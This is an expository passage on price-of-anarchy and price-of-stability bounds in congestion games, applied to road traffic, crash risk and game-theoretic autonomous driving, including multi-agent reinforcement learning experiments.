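$$\frac{(z+1)^{2p+1} - z^{p+1}(z+2)^p}{(z+1)^{p+1} - z^{p+1} - (z+2)^p + (z+1)^p}.$$

| Degree of the cost | Worst ratio, nonatomic | Worst ratio, atomic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 9.58 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 41.5 |
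| 4 | 2.15 | 267.6 |

A game with four agents and eight resources can reach the ratio of 9.58. Four of the resources have a cost per user equal to the square of their load, and the other four have a cost of 11 times the square. In the optimum, each agent has one resource of each type to itself, so its cost is 1 + 11 = 12. In the bad equilibrium, each agent uses three resources of the first type, each with three users, and two of the second type, each with two users, so its cost is 27 + 88 = 115. An agent that switched alone to its optimal pair would have a cost of 16 + 99 = 115, so it has no incentive to switch.

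Traffic engineers usually model delay with polynomials of degree 4, for which the price of anarchy bound is 2.15 in nonatomic games and 267.6 in atomic games. The nonatomic bound is the right one for commuters because there are so many of them. *When Is Selfish Routing Bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) describes work by Feldman and others showing that the price of anarchy of atomic games converges to the nonatomic value as the number of players grows. This result gives no guarantee for a game with few players, such as five aircraft in one sector.

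Some costs grow faster than any polynomial. Roughgarden considers a queue with delay 1/(*u* − *x*), where *u* is its capacity, and finds a worst ratio of

$$\frac12\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{u_{min}}{u_{min} - R_{max}}}\right),$$

where $u_{min}$ is the smallest capacity in the network and $R_{max}$ the most traffic it has to carry. This has no limit as traffic approaches capacity. The curve for conflicts with avoidance manoeuvres has the same shape, minus a constant that makes an empty sky free of conflicts. Applying the method of Correa and colleagues to it gives a worst nonatomic ratio of about 1.5 if density stays below half the maximum, 1.9 at four-fifths and 5.8 at 99%.

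Even for costs like these, selfish drivers incur no more total delay than a planner would when routing twice as much traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos proved this for any continuous cost that never falls as traffic grows. For linear costs, Correa and colleagues show that the bound holds with only 5/4 times as much traffic. Selfish routing may still be far from optimal, since twice the traffic may cause very long delays on a road that is close to capacity.

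### The best equilibrium

The three-agent game has a socially optimal equilibrium as well as a very bad one, and a road authority or an industry standard might be able to steer agents to the optimal one. The price of stability measures how much worse a game's best equilibrium is than its social optimum.

To bound it, one needs an equilibrium that is sure to be fairly good, and the potential Φ supplies one. Since every selfish move lowers Φ, the arrangement with the lowest Φ is always an equilibrium. If each resource costs its load, a resource with *x* users adds $x(x+1)/2$ to Φ and $x^2$ to the social cost. So Φ is at least half of the social cost and never more than all of it. Let $a$ minimise Φ and let $a^*$ be the optimum. Then

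$$\tfrac12 C(a) \le \Phi(a) \le \Phi(a^*) \le C(a^*),$$

and the price of stability is at most 2.

Christodoulou and colleagues get a sharper result by using the fact that $a$ is an equilibrium as well as a minimum of Φ. They take the inequality from the 5/2 proof, multiply it by 1/√3, and add $\Phi(a) \le \Phi(a^*)$. The sum gives

$$\frac{C(a)}{C(a^*)} \le 1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt3} \approx 1.577.$$

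This is the exact price of stability for linear atomic games. Examples approach it only as the number of agents grows, and they are much more complicated than the three-agent game. In nonatomic games with one type of vehicle, the two ratios are equal, as on Pigou's roads. The price of stability is therefore the figure in the middle column of the table.

If agents switch only when their current cost is more than 1 + ε times what it would be elsewhere, more arrangements count as equilibria. This raises the price of anarchy and lowers the price of stability. With linear costs and ε = 0.1, the atomic price of anarchy rises from 2.5 to about 2.9, while the price of stability falls to at most 1.49. At ε = 1, the optimum itself becomes an equilibrium, so agents that tolerate up to twice the cost of their best alternative will stay at the optimum if they start there.

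### Costs that fall as more agents share them

The gap between the best and worst equilibrium is widest when sharing a resource lowers each user's cost. Suppose several operators can equip a route with roadside sensors, and everyone who uses the route pays an equal share. One route needs sensors that cost 1 and another needs sensors that cost *n*. If all *n* operators use the expensive route, each pays 1, and an operator that switched to the cheap route alone would also pay 1. Staying on the expensive route is therefore an equilibrium, with a total cost of *n* instead of 1. The ratio to the optimal cost cannot exceed *n*, because at equilibrium no agent pays more than it would pay alone on its optimal route, and that is at most *n* times its share of the cost in the optimum.

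The best equilibrium is much better. Anshelevich and colleagues showed that the price of stability is at most the harmonic number

$$H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n,$$

which is about 2.9 for 10 agents and 5.2 for 100. A resource with total cost *c* and *k* users adds $c\,(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k)$ to Φ. That is at least *c* and at most $c\,H_n$, so the arrangement with the lowest Φ costs at most $H_n$ times the optimum.

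No smaller bound is possible for one-way networks. In an example that shows this, agent *i* has a private route that costs 1/*i*, and all agents can share another route that costs 1.01 in total. If ten agents share it, each pays 0.101, so the tenth leaves for its private route at 0.1. The remaining nine then pay 0.112 each, so the ninth leaves for its own at 0.111. This continues until nobody is left on the shared route, so the only equilibrium costs 2.93, while the optimum costs 1.01. On two-way streets the ratio may be much lower. Christodoulou, Chung and colleagues found in *On the Price of Stability for Undirected Network Design* that it is exactly 4/3 for two agents, is between 1.54 and 1.65 for three, and can reach at least 1.826 with more.

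Safety in numbers is a milder case. Jacobsen estimates that each cyclist's risk falls with the 0.6 power of the number of cyclists. The same two arguments give a worst ratio of $n^{0.6}$, or about 16 for 100 cyclists, and a price of stability of at most 2.5 for any number. Cyclists could all be stuck on a dangerous street because the safer one is empty and nobody would reduce their risk by moving there alone. They would all be safer if they moved together.

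### Why measured ratios are usually close to 1

A worst-case ratio can greatly overstate the inefficiency of traffic in an actual city. Pigou's two roads, with travel times 1 and *x*, illustrate this when the amount of traffic *M* varies.

| Traffic | Total at equilibrium | Optimal total | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *M* up to 1/2 | *M*² | *M*² | 1 |
| *M* from 1/2 to 1 | *M*² | *M* − 1/4 | rises from 1 to 4/3 |
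| *M* above 1 | *M* | *M* − 1/4 | falls towards 1 |

The ratio peaks at *M* = 1, where drivers are about to start using the first road, and falls to 1.09 by *M* = 3. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019), in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, prove that with linear costs and a single origin and destination, the ratio can peak only at a traffic level where the set of lowest-cost routes changes, as it does here.

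Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy tends to 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic in any nonatomic network with polynomial costs. They also compute it for a standard model of the roads of Sioux Falls, with 528 pairs of origins and destinations. It is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, and about 1.005 at the median load of 360,000. A study of commuting students in Singapore gave an upper estimate of between 1.11 and 1.22.

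The cost functions do have to grow regularly. In a three-road counterexample from the same paper, two of the costs are $x^d$ multiplied by a factor that oscillates slowly with the logarithm of the traffic. The costs are smooth and convex, but the ratio is never close to 1. Real roads seem unlikely to have such costs.

Correa and colleagues offer another reason for low ratios, which applies at moderate loads too. Most of a rush-hour trip is time the driver would have spent on an empty road anyway. If that fixed part is at least a share η of the equilibrium cost on every road, the bound falls to

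$$\frac{1}{1 - (1-\eta)\beta},$$

where β is the value of μ for the class of costs, 1/4 for linear ones and about 0.535 for degree 4. If congestion at most doubles travel times, η is 1/2 and the degree-4 bound drops from 2.15 to 1.365. The largest ratio in one set of realistic road networks was 1.15.

These reassuring results do not necessarily apply to crashes. The fixed part of crash risk is the risk of hitting something when no other vehicles are around. Where most crashes involve other vehicles, η is small and the bound hardly improves. A ratio near 1 in heavy traffic means only that a planner could do little better by rerouting vehicles without removing any, so the road may still be very dangerous.

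### Human and automated vehicles on the same roads

All the bounds so far assume that a road's cost depends on how many vehicles are on it, not which ones. Automated vehicles can break this assumption by driving close together in platoons, which take up less room than the same number of human-driven vehicles. *The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2017) shows that the price of anarchy is then unbounded, even if costs are linear.

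The simplest example, from *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2018), has two roads. The first always has a delay of 1. The second has a delay of ζ times the number of human drivers on it, and automated vehicles add nothing. There is 1 unit of automated traffic and 1/ζ units of human traffic. Selfish human drivers fill the second road until its delay also reaches 1, so everyone has a delay of 1 and the total is 1 + 1/ζ. A planner would send the human drivers down the first road, where their delay is still 1, and the automated vehicles down the second, where they would have no delay. The optimal total is therefore 1/ζ, and the price of anarchy is ζ + 1. Every equilibrium of this game has the same total delay, so the price of stability is also ζ + 1.

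The ratio becomes enormous only when ζ is extreme, and real vehicles differ less than that. Lazar and colleagues measure the difference by *k*, the most that one type of vehicle adds to congestion relative to the other on the same road. They expect *k* to lie between 1 and 4, and cite estimates that a vehicle outside a platoon needs about 2.5 times as much headway as one inside. For linear costs and *k* below 4, the price of anarchy is at most 4/(4 − *k*), which equals the familiar 4/3 at *k* = 1 and about 2.7 at *k* = 2.5.

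With degree-4 costs, the same *k* can raise the price of anarchy far more. Suppose human drivers take up *k* times as much room as automated vehicles on one road, and the reverse is true on another. Lazar and colleagues suggest this could happen if automated cars keep short gaps on a highway but long ones in a neighbourhood, to protect pedestrians. If each type ends up on the road where it takes up more room, both roads cost $k^4$ times what they would if the types swapped places, yet no single driver gains by switching roads. At *k* = 2.5 this ratio is 39, and the general upper bound on the price of anarchy is 84. The swapped arrangement is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability here is 1, and no driver would gain by breaking a rule that assigned each type to its better road.

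Trucks raise a similar problem, since they add more collision risk than cars do. Neither paper covers that case, because both assume that the two types suffer equally from congestion, whereas a truck usually suffers less harm than the car it hits.

### How fragile the worst case is

In the three-agent game, each agent's cost is 5 whether it stays on its long route or switches. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) proved in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that in any atomic congestion game that attains the worst ratio for its class, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium choice and its choice in the social optimum, given what the others are doing. The result assumes convex costs that never fall with the load, and it also holds under a broad class of tolls. Without tolls, it follows from the derivation of λ/(1 − μ). The second line of that derivation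 uses the fact that no agent can lower its cost by switching alone, and if the ratio equals the bound, that line must be an equality.

Hill and colleagues infer that such equilibria are probably rare, since they need finely tuned costs, and that agents could escape them by randomising among equally good choices. The three-agent game supports the second point. If one agent switches to its short route, its cost stays at 5 and the total cost rises from 15 to 16. Each of the other two can then lower its own cost by switching, and once both have switched, the total is 6.

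However, the theorem applies only to games that attain the worst ratio exactly, and a game can come close to that ratio with no agent indifferent between staying and switching. Suppose each *g* in the three-agent game costs twice its load. When all three agents take their long routes, each has a cost of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and switching alone would raise it to 4 + 3 = 7, so all three strictly prefer to stay. Each agent's cost at the optimum is 3, so the ratio is 2. If each *g* costs 1.01 times its load instead, the agents still strictly prefer to stay, and the ratio is 2.49.

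To describe such cases, the paper defines a *stability margin S*, which is the total extra cost that agents would incur by switching one at a time to their optimal choices, divided by the social cost at equilibrium. Putting *S* into the second line of the derivation gives the bound

$$\frac{\lambda}{1 - \mu + S},$$

or 1 if that is larger. In the example with the doubled cost, *S* is 3/18 = 1/6, and the bound is 5/3 ÷ 5/6 = 2, exactly the ratio found. So a strong preference for the equilibrium does rule out a very bad ratio, but the bound declines only gradually. Even agents that would pay 10% more by switching could be at an equilibrium 2.17 times as costly as the optimum.

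Indifference does not guarantee that agents will leave a bad equilibrium either. Drivers on Pigou's two roads are indifferent at equilibrium, but any who switch to the first road soon have a reason to return. In the three-agent game with the doubled cost, the first agent to switch raises its own cost from 6 to 7 until another follows, even though the other two would gain by following.

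## Driving as a game over positions in space and time

The bounds in the previous section depend on how many vehicles use each road. But two cars can use the same road all day without coming near each other, because a collision depends on where each car is at each moment. In a game about collisions, drivers therefore choose trajectories instead of routes. A trajectory is a path and the car's position on it at every moment.

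### Avoiding collisions first

*Urban Driving Games with Lexicographic Preferences and Socially Efficient Nash Equilibria* (Zanardi, Mion and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which every driver puts avoiding collisions above everything else. A driver compares two trajectories by their collision costs and considers personal costs, such as time and comfort, only if the collision costs are equal, so no saving of time can make up for a collision. This is called a *lexicographic preference* because dictionaries order words in the same way, comparing the second letters only when the first letters match.

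Suppose two cars reach an unmarked crossing together. Each can cross now or a few seconds later, and they collide if both choose the same time. Crossing later delays car A by 2 seconds and car B by 6 seconds. (These numbers and those in the other small examples below are invented.) There are two equilibria, one in which A waits and the total delay is 2 seconds, and one in which B waits and the total delay is 6 seconds. In both, either car would cause a collision by changing its choice alone.

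Miller and Mitra, in *Multi-agent motion planning using differential games with lexicographic preferences*, write out a potential for games of this kind. Let $f_{ij}$ be the collision cost between cars *i* and *j*, which is the same for both, and let $g_i$ be the personal cost of car *i*. The potential is then the pair

$$P = \Big(\tfrac12\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i} f_{ij},\ \ \sum_i g_i\Big),$$

in which the second entry again matters only when the first entries are equal. When one car changes its trajectory, only the pairs that include this car change. The double sum counts each pair twice and the factor of one half corrects for that, so the first entry changes by as much as the car's own collision cost. The second entry changes by as much as its personal cost. Every change that a driver prefers therefore lowers *P*, and the trajectories with the lowest *P* are an equilibrium.

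A planner who ranks total collision cost first and total personal cost second would choose the same trajectories. This ranking gives the same order as *P*, because halving the collision cost doesn't change any comparison. The price of stability is therefore 1, and engineers can find an efficient equilibrium by solving a single control problem in which one imaginary controller steers all the cars.

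The price of anarchy has no upper limit. At the crossing it is 6/2 = 3, and it would be 30 if B were an ambulance with a waiting cost of 60. A common way to look for an equilibrium is *iterated best response*, in which drivers take turns switching to the plan that is best for them given everyone else's current plan. If both cars start out planning to cross now, whichever reconsiders first ends up waiting, so this method can easily end at the worse equilibrium, where B waits.

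Equilibria can even include collisions, because each driver takes into account only their own collisions. Suppose a car with failed brakes is about to hit the car in front, which could escape only into the next lane, where a third car is in the way. The third driver could open a gap by slowing down and losing one second, but has no reason to, because the third car is not going to be hit. The driver in front gains nothing by changing lanes, because that would only swap one collision for another. No driver can do better alone, although these two could prevent the crash together.

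A game that has a potential can still be inefficient. Miller and Mitra extend the game to races, in which each driver's personal cost is $g_i$ minus the sum of everyone else's, and show that *P* is still a potential. With three cars, the personal costs add up to $-\sum_i g_i$, so the collision-free trajectories with the lowest *P* have the highest total cost.

Some driving games have no potential. For example, a car may save fuel by following closely behind a truck whose driver wants nobody close behind. On a two-lane road, one of them always has a reason to change lanes, so there is no pure equilibrium. *Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Tseng and colleagues, 2023) replaces such a game with the nearest one that has a potential. It also calculates how far off the cost functions can be before the equilibrium of the replacement stops being an equilibrium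 of the real game. The same margin is useful when a car has to estimate what other drivers want.

### Drivers with different priorities

An ambulance driver may rank reaching the hospital above obeying the speed limit, while the driver of a passenger car may do the opposite. Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, give each driver a separate list of priorities and call the result a game of ordered preference. Collision avoidance is a constraint that all drivers share, not an item on their lists, so at an equilibrium no driver can do better by their own ranking without coming too close to another car.

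The algorithm for computing such an equilibrium starts with a driver's highest priority and derives the conditions an optimal trajectory must satisfy. These conditions become constraints on the choice for the second priority, and so on down the list. Some of the constraints require that at least one of two quantities be zero, which standard solvers handle badly. The algorithm therefore allows a small violation at first and reduces it in steps, using each solution as the starting guess for the next.

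Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm with an ambulance behind two cars on a 56-metre stretch of road, using 100 starting positions chosen so that the drivers could not all get everything they wanted. It converged in 94 cases. In the other six, the three vehicles were almost in a straight line, and the researchers suspect that these cases lie on the boundary between different ways of passing.

They also tried the usual shortcut of adding up each driver's goals with weights of 1, *w* and *w*². A large enough *w* should reproduce the ranking, but even at *w* = 50 this method did not reliably do as well on the highest priority. In one case they examined closely, raising *w* to 30 or 50 left the ambulance farther from its goal than some smaller values did. They attribute this to the numerical difficulty of solving problems with very unequal weights.

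This makes it hard to calculate a price of anarchy, because the ratio needs one number per driver, and those numbers must add up to a total that a planner would want to minimise. The ambulance and the car disagree on whether a minute of delay is worse than speeding. Lee and colleagues do not report a price of anarchy. Their method finds only local equilibria, in which no driver can do better by slightly changing trajectory, and the size of the problem grows exponentially with the number of priorities. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) uses iterated best response to save computation, with each driver's plan from the previous moment as the first guess.

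### Road cells at moments in time

In *How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (2022), Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues obtained what they describe as the first price of anarchy bounds for driving games. They replaced the strict ranking with a single scale for all costs. A driver's cost is the sum of a *proximity cost*, which depends on the distance to other cars, and a *personal cost*, which depends only on the driver's own trajectory. This let them treat driving as a congestion game.

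The model divides the road into a grid of cells and time into steps, and each resource in the game is one cell at one step. A trajectory uses the cells that the car covers at each step. Two cars share a resource only when they cover the same cell at the same step, so cars that pass the same spot ten seconds apart share none.

With a single grid, a car would incur no greater penalty for a near miss than for driving on an empty road. The model therefore has several copies of the grid, called *proximity levels*. On the first copy a car uses only the cells it physically covers, and on each further copy it uses all cells within a larger radius, so two cars overlap on the outer levels before they touch. In one of the paper's examples the cells are half a metre wide and the radii are 1.5, 3.5 and 6 metres, so two cars begin to overlap on the outermost level when they are about 12 metres apart.

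Suppose, for simplicity, that the road has one lane, that a car uses 1 cell on the first level, 3 on the second and 5 on the third, and that its cost for each cell equals the number of cars in that cell. A car alone on the road then has a proximity cost of 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 at each time step. A second car adds the following amount.

| Distance between the cars, in cells | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
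| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proximity cost added to each car | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Giving the inner levels more weight makes the cost fall faster with distance. Zanardi and colleagues show that suitable weights give curves similar to the distance penalties common in robotics. The cost of a cell can also be a higher power of the number of cars in it. With degree 1, each additional neighbour at a given distance adds the same amount, as in most published driving games and as one would expect if the danger comes from pairs of cars. With degree 2 or 3, the fourth nearby car adds more to a driver's cost than the second.

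A personal cost can be modeled as a fixed-cost resource that only one vehicle uses. Adding it preserves the game's potential function, so the game still has a pure equilibrium.

But when all costs are on one scale, the best equilibrium may no longer be the social optimum. Suppose a driver could drop back at a personal cost of 3, which would remove a proximity cost of 2 for that driver and another 2 for the car ahead. The total cost would fall by 1, but the driver's own cost would rise by 1, so the driver stays close. Drivers who rank proximity first never accept a higher proximity cost to avoid a personal one. With degree 1, the price of stability is at most 1.577, the same bound as for linear congestion games in general.

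### A bound that improves with personal costs

The general bounds for congestion games apply directly to this game, but they don't account for personal costs. If drivers cared only about their own comfort and progress, no driver's choice would affect anyone else and the price of anarchy would be 1, so the bound should fall as personal costs matter more.

Zanardi and colleagues use a parameter $\alpha^*$ to compare drivers' personal costs with their proximity costs. It is the largest number for which every driver's personal cost is at least $\alpha^*$ times that driver's proximity cost, both at every equilibrium and at the social optimum. If $\alpha^*$ is 1, for example, proximity makes up at most half of each driver's total cost in these outcomes.

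For degree 1, the new bound follows from the inequality that gave 5/2 in the previous section. Let *X* and *G* be the total proximity cost and the total personal cost at an equilibrium, and let *X*\* and *G*\* be the same totals at the optimum. If each driver in turn switches alone to his or her optimal trajectory, the personal costs of these switches add up to exactly *G*\*, since they do not depend on anyone else. The proximity costs add up to at most $\tfrac53 X^* + \tfrac13 X$, by smoothness. No driver gains by switching, so

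$$X + G \le \tfrac53 X^* + \tfrac13 X + G^*.$$

Now write *C* = *X* + *G* for the total cost at the equilibrium and *C*\* for the total at the optimum. The inequality becomes

$$C - \tfrac13 X \le C^* + \tfrac23 X^*.$$

By the definition of $\alpha^*$, *X* is at most $C/(1+\alpha^*)$ and *X*\* is at most $C^*/(1+\alpha^*)$. Putting these in and simplifying gives

$$\frac{C}{C^*} \le \frac{5+3\alpha^*}{2+3\alpha^*}.$$

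This is 2.5 when $\alpha^*$ is 0, 8/5 = 1.6 when it is 1, and 17/14, or about 1.21, when it is 4. The theorem covers any degree *d*. Let *k* be the largest whole number that does not exceed the positive solution of $(1+\alpha^*)x^{d+1} = (x+1)^d + \alpha^*$. The price of anarchy is then at most

$$\frac{(k+1)^{2d+1} - k^{d+1}(k+2)^d + \alpha^*\big((k+1)^{d+1}-k^{d+1}\big)}{(1+\alpha^*)\big((k+1)^{d+1}-k^{d+1}\big) - (k+2)^d + (k+1)^d}.$$

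| Degree of the proximity cost | $\alpha^*$ = 0 | $\alpha^*$ = 1 | $\alpha^*$ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 3.33 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 41.5 | 10.5 | 2.88 |

$\alpha^*$ depends on all the equilibria, which nobody can list in advance. Zanardi and colleagues point out that a safe estimate is the lowest possible personal cost divided by the highest possible proximity cost. They consider it reasonable to assume that cars do not collide at an equilibrium or at the optimum, which would keep the highest proximity cost small. But the model does not rule out equilibria like the one with the failed brakes, and a single one can lower $\alpha^*$. However, the proof uses only the totals over all drivers, so one driver with a small personal cost does not necessarily weaken the bound.

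A more serious problem is that a car has a proximity cost of 9 even on an empty road. The bound of 2.5 depends on a fixed charge of this kind, as it does in the three-agent game. With degree 1, the charge equals the cost that a second car would add if it were in exactly the same place, whatever the radii and weights. Subtracting the charge from everyone's cost would change no driver's decision, and Zanardi and colleagues do remove such constants when they plot the cost against the number of nearby cars. But subtracting it would change the ratio, as the two cars at the crossing show. Suppose each car in the crossing has a proximity cost of *a* times the number of cars there at that moment. Car B is willing to wait only if sharing the crossing would add at least 6 to its cost, so *a* has to be at least 6. With *a* = 6, each car has a proximity cost of 6 even when it crosses alone. The total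 is 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 if B waits and 6 + 6 + 2 = 14 if A waits, for a ratio of about 1.29. Without the fixed charge, the totals are 6 and 2, and the ratio is 3, which is above the 2.5 limit.

The fixed charge also makes a high $\alpha^*$ hard to reach. On the one-lane road, $\alpha^*$ = 4 would require an average personal cost of at least 36 per time step, four times the cost one car adds by being on top of another. It is not known whether the bound is tight, because the games that reach 2.5 may not correspond to any arrangement of cars on a road.

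### What trained cars did

Zanardi and colleagues also trained driving policies in a simulator called SMARTS, using an intersection and a merge, each with two, three or four cars. Each car observed its own state and that of every vehicle within 50 metres, and chose at each step whether to keep its lane, slow down, or change lanes to the left or right. It lost reward for being close to other cars, taking time and accelerating hard, with one-time penalties for crashing or leaving the road. It received a one-time bonus for arriving, and a small reward for getting closer to its destination, which made training faster.

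The researchers trained the policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. To estimate the social optimum, they trained one joint policy that received all the cars' observations and controlled every car. To find equilibria, they trained a separate policy for each car, all at the same time, and repeated this many times. They then divided the cost of the worst set of separate policies by the cost of the best outcome they saw, averaging over 200 simulated drives because the policies are partly random.

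| Scenario | Cars | Usable training runs | Observed ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersection | 2 | 8 | 1.28 |
| Intersection | 3 | 6 | 1.22 |
| Intersection | 4 | 5 | 1.18 |
| Merge | 2 | 10 | 1.41 |
| Merge | 3 | 10 | 1.16 |
| Merge | 4 | 7 | 1.27 |

Different runs produced different conventions about who goes first. At the intersection with four cars, one run ended with a crossing order close to the lowest social cost, while others settled on less efficient orders. The same happened at the merge. Zanardi and colleagues call these conventions "driving cultures". No car can gradually move a group from one order to another, because partway through the change two cars would have to be in the same place at the same time. All the cars in a run learned together, so each had already adapted to that run's culture.

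The results suggest, as Zanardi and colleagues conclude, that cars that learn side by side can do nearly as well as cars under central control, at least in small scenes. But the true price of anarchy could be well above 1.41. Each case had at most ten usable runs, counting both joint and separate runs, so the worst equilibrium may well not be among them. The joint policy may also be only a local optimum, because it has to choose actions for all the cars at once, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of cars. If a better joint policy exists, the ratio's denominator is too large, which makes the ratio too small. The researchers acknowledge that their figures underestimate the real ones.

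It is also uncertain whether the separate policies were at an equilibrium. Zanardi and colleagues accepted a run once its social cost had settled, and cited proofs that this kind of learning converges in potential games. They did not report testing whether one car could gain by retraining while the others kept their policies.

The proofs may not cover these games either. *Markov α-Potential Games* (2023) studies congestion games played over many steps, where the agents' use of resources affects the situation they face next. It shows that such a game is approximately a potential game and bounds the error. (The α in the title is this error and is unrelated to $\alpha^*$.) The bound rises with how much the agents' choices influence the next situation and falls with the number of agents. The guarantee is therefore weak for four cars at an intersection, because they are few and each has a large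 influence.

The ratios also do not test the theorem, because the simulated cars had a penalty based on distance instead of the cost of shared cells, so they had no fixed charge on an empty road. A ratio also depends on where zero is set, and the paper does not specify whether the social cost includes the bonus for arriving.

### Cars that react to each other

The theorem covers *open-loop strategies*, in which each driver commits to a whole trajectory at the start. The trained cars, like real ones, watched each other and reacted, so the proof doesn't carry over to them. The proof relies on the number of cars in any cell rising by at most one when a driver switches trajectory, because everyone else stays on course. If the other drivers follow policies instead, their policies stay the same but their cars may brake, swerve or speed up in response, so a cell could gain several cars at once.

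Letting one car react to the other can help or hurt. In the merge from the first section, the worse equilibrium had the ramp car waiting while the freeway car held its speed, for a total cost of 4 instead of 2. If the ramp car moves first and the freeway car can see it, the freeway car will ease off, because its own cost is then 2 instead of 9. The ramp car can foresee this, so it merges, and only the better outcome remains. If the freeway car moves first, it commits to holding its speed and the ramp car waits, which leaves only the worse outcome.

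In *The Sequential Price of Anarchy for Affine Congestion Games with Few Players*, de Jong and Uetz study congestion games in which players move one after another and each makes the best choice after every possible sequence of earlier moves. With linear costs, the worst ratio of total equilibrium cost to the optimal total is 1.5 for two players and about 2.13 for three, compared with 2.5 when three players choose simultaneously.

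With more players, the advantage can disappear. *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* considers *n* drivers who share an origin and destination. When they choose simultaneously, the price of anarchy is at most (5*n* − 2)/(2*n* + 1), which is always below 2.5. When they choose in turn, it can be unbounded, even though the costs are still linear. A bound for simultaneous choices does not carry over because the outcome of sequential play need not be an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, as *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* (2022) notes. Each player in these games moves only once, whereas two cars at a merge react to each other many times.

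Players can react continuously in *differential games*, where their actions jointly steer a shared state. Başar and Zhu (2011), in *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games*, compare the worst equilibrium when players observe the current state with the worst equilibrium when they commit in advance. For one class of games with many players, the ratio of the first cost to the second lies between √2/2 and √2, so reacting can raise the cost of the worst equilibrium by up to 41% or lower it by up to 29%. A factor of √2 would raise the bound of 2.5 to about 3.5, but there is no reason to expect it to apply to traffic, because these games have a single number as their state and quadratic costs, which poorly describe four cars avoiding a collision.

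*Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has the closest result for trained policies. It studies agents whose movements depend only on their own state and actions, as a car's do, but whose rewards depend on everyone. If a smoothness inequality holds at every time step with the same two constants, the resulting bound holds for the whole game. The inequality behind the 2.5 bound holds for each cell and therefore for each time step, so the bound should extend to cars whose movements are partly random. But each agent's policy may use only that agent's own state, so a car can correct for a slippery road but can't see the car beside it. Zhang and colleagues call this a major limitation and leave policies that observe neighbours to future work.

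They also show that knowing the price of anarchy at each step is not enough. In their counterexample, two agents each choose A or B at the start, and the choice fixes their positions in two later stages. In the first, each agent receives 2 if they chose alike and 0 otherwise. In the second, each receives 0 if both chose A, 1 if they chose differently, and 2 if both chose B.

With rewards, the price of anarchy is the best total divided by the worst equilibrium total. In the first stage alone, the worst equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds, which gives an expected reward of 1 instead of 2, so the price of anarchy is 2. In the second stage alone, both choose B, which is the optimum, so it is 1. In the game as a whole, there is an equilibrium in which both choose A with probability 3/4 and expect 7/4, when they could have had 4. The ratio is 16/7, or about 2.29, which is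 worse than in either stage.

Earlier extensions of smoothness to games with many steps do not require such blind policies, but they impose the inequality on each agent's expected total reward over the whole game, which Zhang and colleagues point out is usually hard to compute. For a driving policy, this would require knowing how every car would fare after every possible change in another car's behaviour.

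Many planners avoid the problem by replanning. The cars in Lee and colleagues' simulations repeatedly compute a complete plan and carry out only its first step. Each plan may be in equilibrium with the other cars' plans when it is computed, but the trajectory formed by these first steps need not be an equilibrium of the whole drive, so the open-loop bound does not apply to it. In *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), each vehicle still chooses a motion plan of fixed length. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) does let agents react to the state they share, and applies its learning algorithms to multi-step congestion games. Its guarantees concern only how fast the agents approach an equilibrium, which could be a bad one.

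## What a bound on total cost says about crashes

The price of anarchy compares totals that combine time, comfort and risk. A total can be very close to the lowest possible even when risk is several times higher than at the optimum.

### Two roads, one of them safer

Suppose Pigou's two roads differ in safety. The safe road takes an hour and has no crash risk. The fast road takes 1 − *b* hours, but each driver on it also runs a crash risk that he or she would give up *bx* hours to avoid, where *x* is the share of drivers on that road. If everyone takes the fast road, each driver's cost is (1 − *b*) + *b* = 1, the same as on the safe road, so nobody gains by switching. For a general split the total is

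$$(1-x) + x\,(1-b+bx) = 1 - bx + bx^2,$$

which is smallest at *x* = 1/2, where it equals 1 − *b*/4. The price of anarchy is therefore 1/(1 − *b*/4).

With *b* = 0.01 and 1,000 drivers, the fast road saves each driver 36 seconds, and the equilibrium costs 1,000 hours, of which 10 are crash cost. At the optimum, half of the drivers take the safe road instead, which adds 5 hours of travel time and cuts the crash cost to 2.5 hours. The total falls only to 997.5 hours, so the ratio of the totals is 1.0025, even though the crash cost at equilibrium is four times its optimal level. That factor of four is the same for every *b*, while the ratio of the totals approaches 1 as *b* shrinks. If the risk grew with the square of the traffic, as it does for three-vehicle crashes, the equilibrium crash cost would be 5.2 times its optimal level, but the ratio of the totals would be only 1.004.

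Real networks offer similar choices. *A Two-Phase Safe Vehicle Routing and Scheduling Problem* (2017) compares several routing plans and finds that the fastest differs considerably from the safest.

A high price of anarchy doesn't imply high risk either. Suppose one road is safe but takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers using it, and the other takes 0.9 hours and carries a single-vehicle crash risk equivalent to another 0.1 hours. All drivers take the safe road at equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is 4/3. At the optimum, half of them take the risky road, so there are more crashes than at equilibrium.

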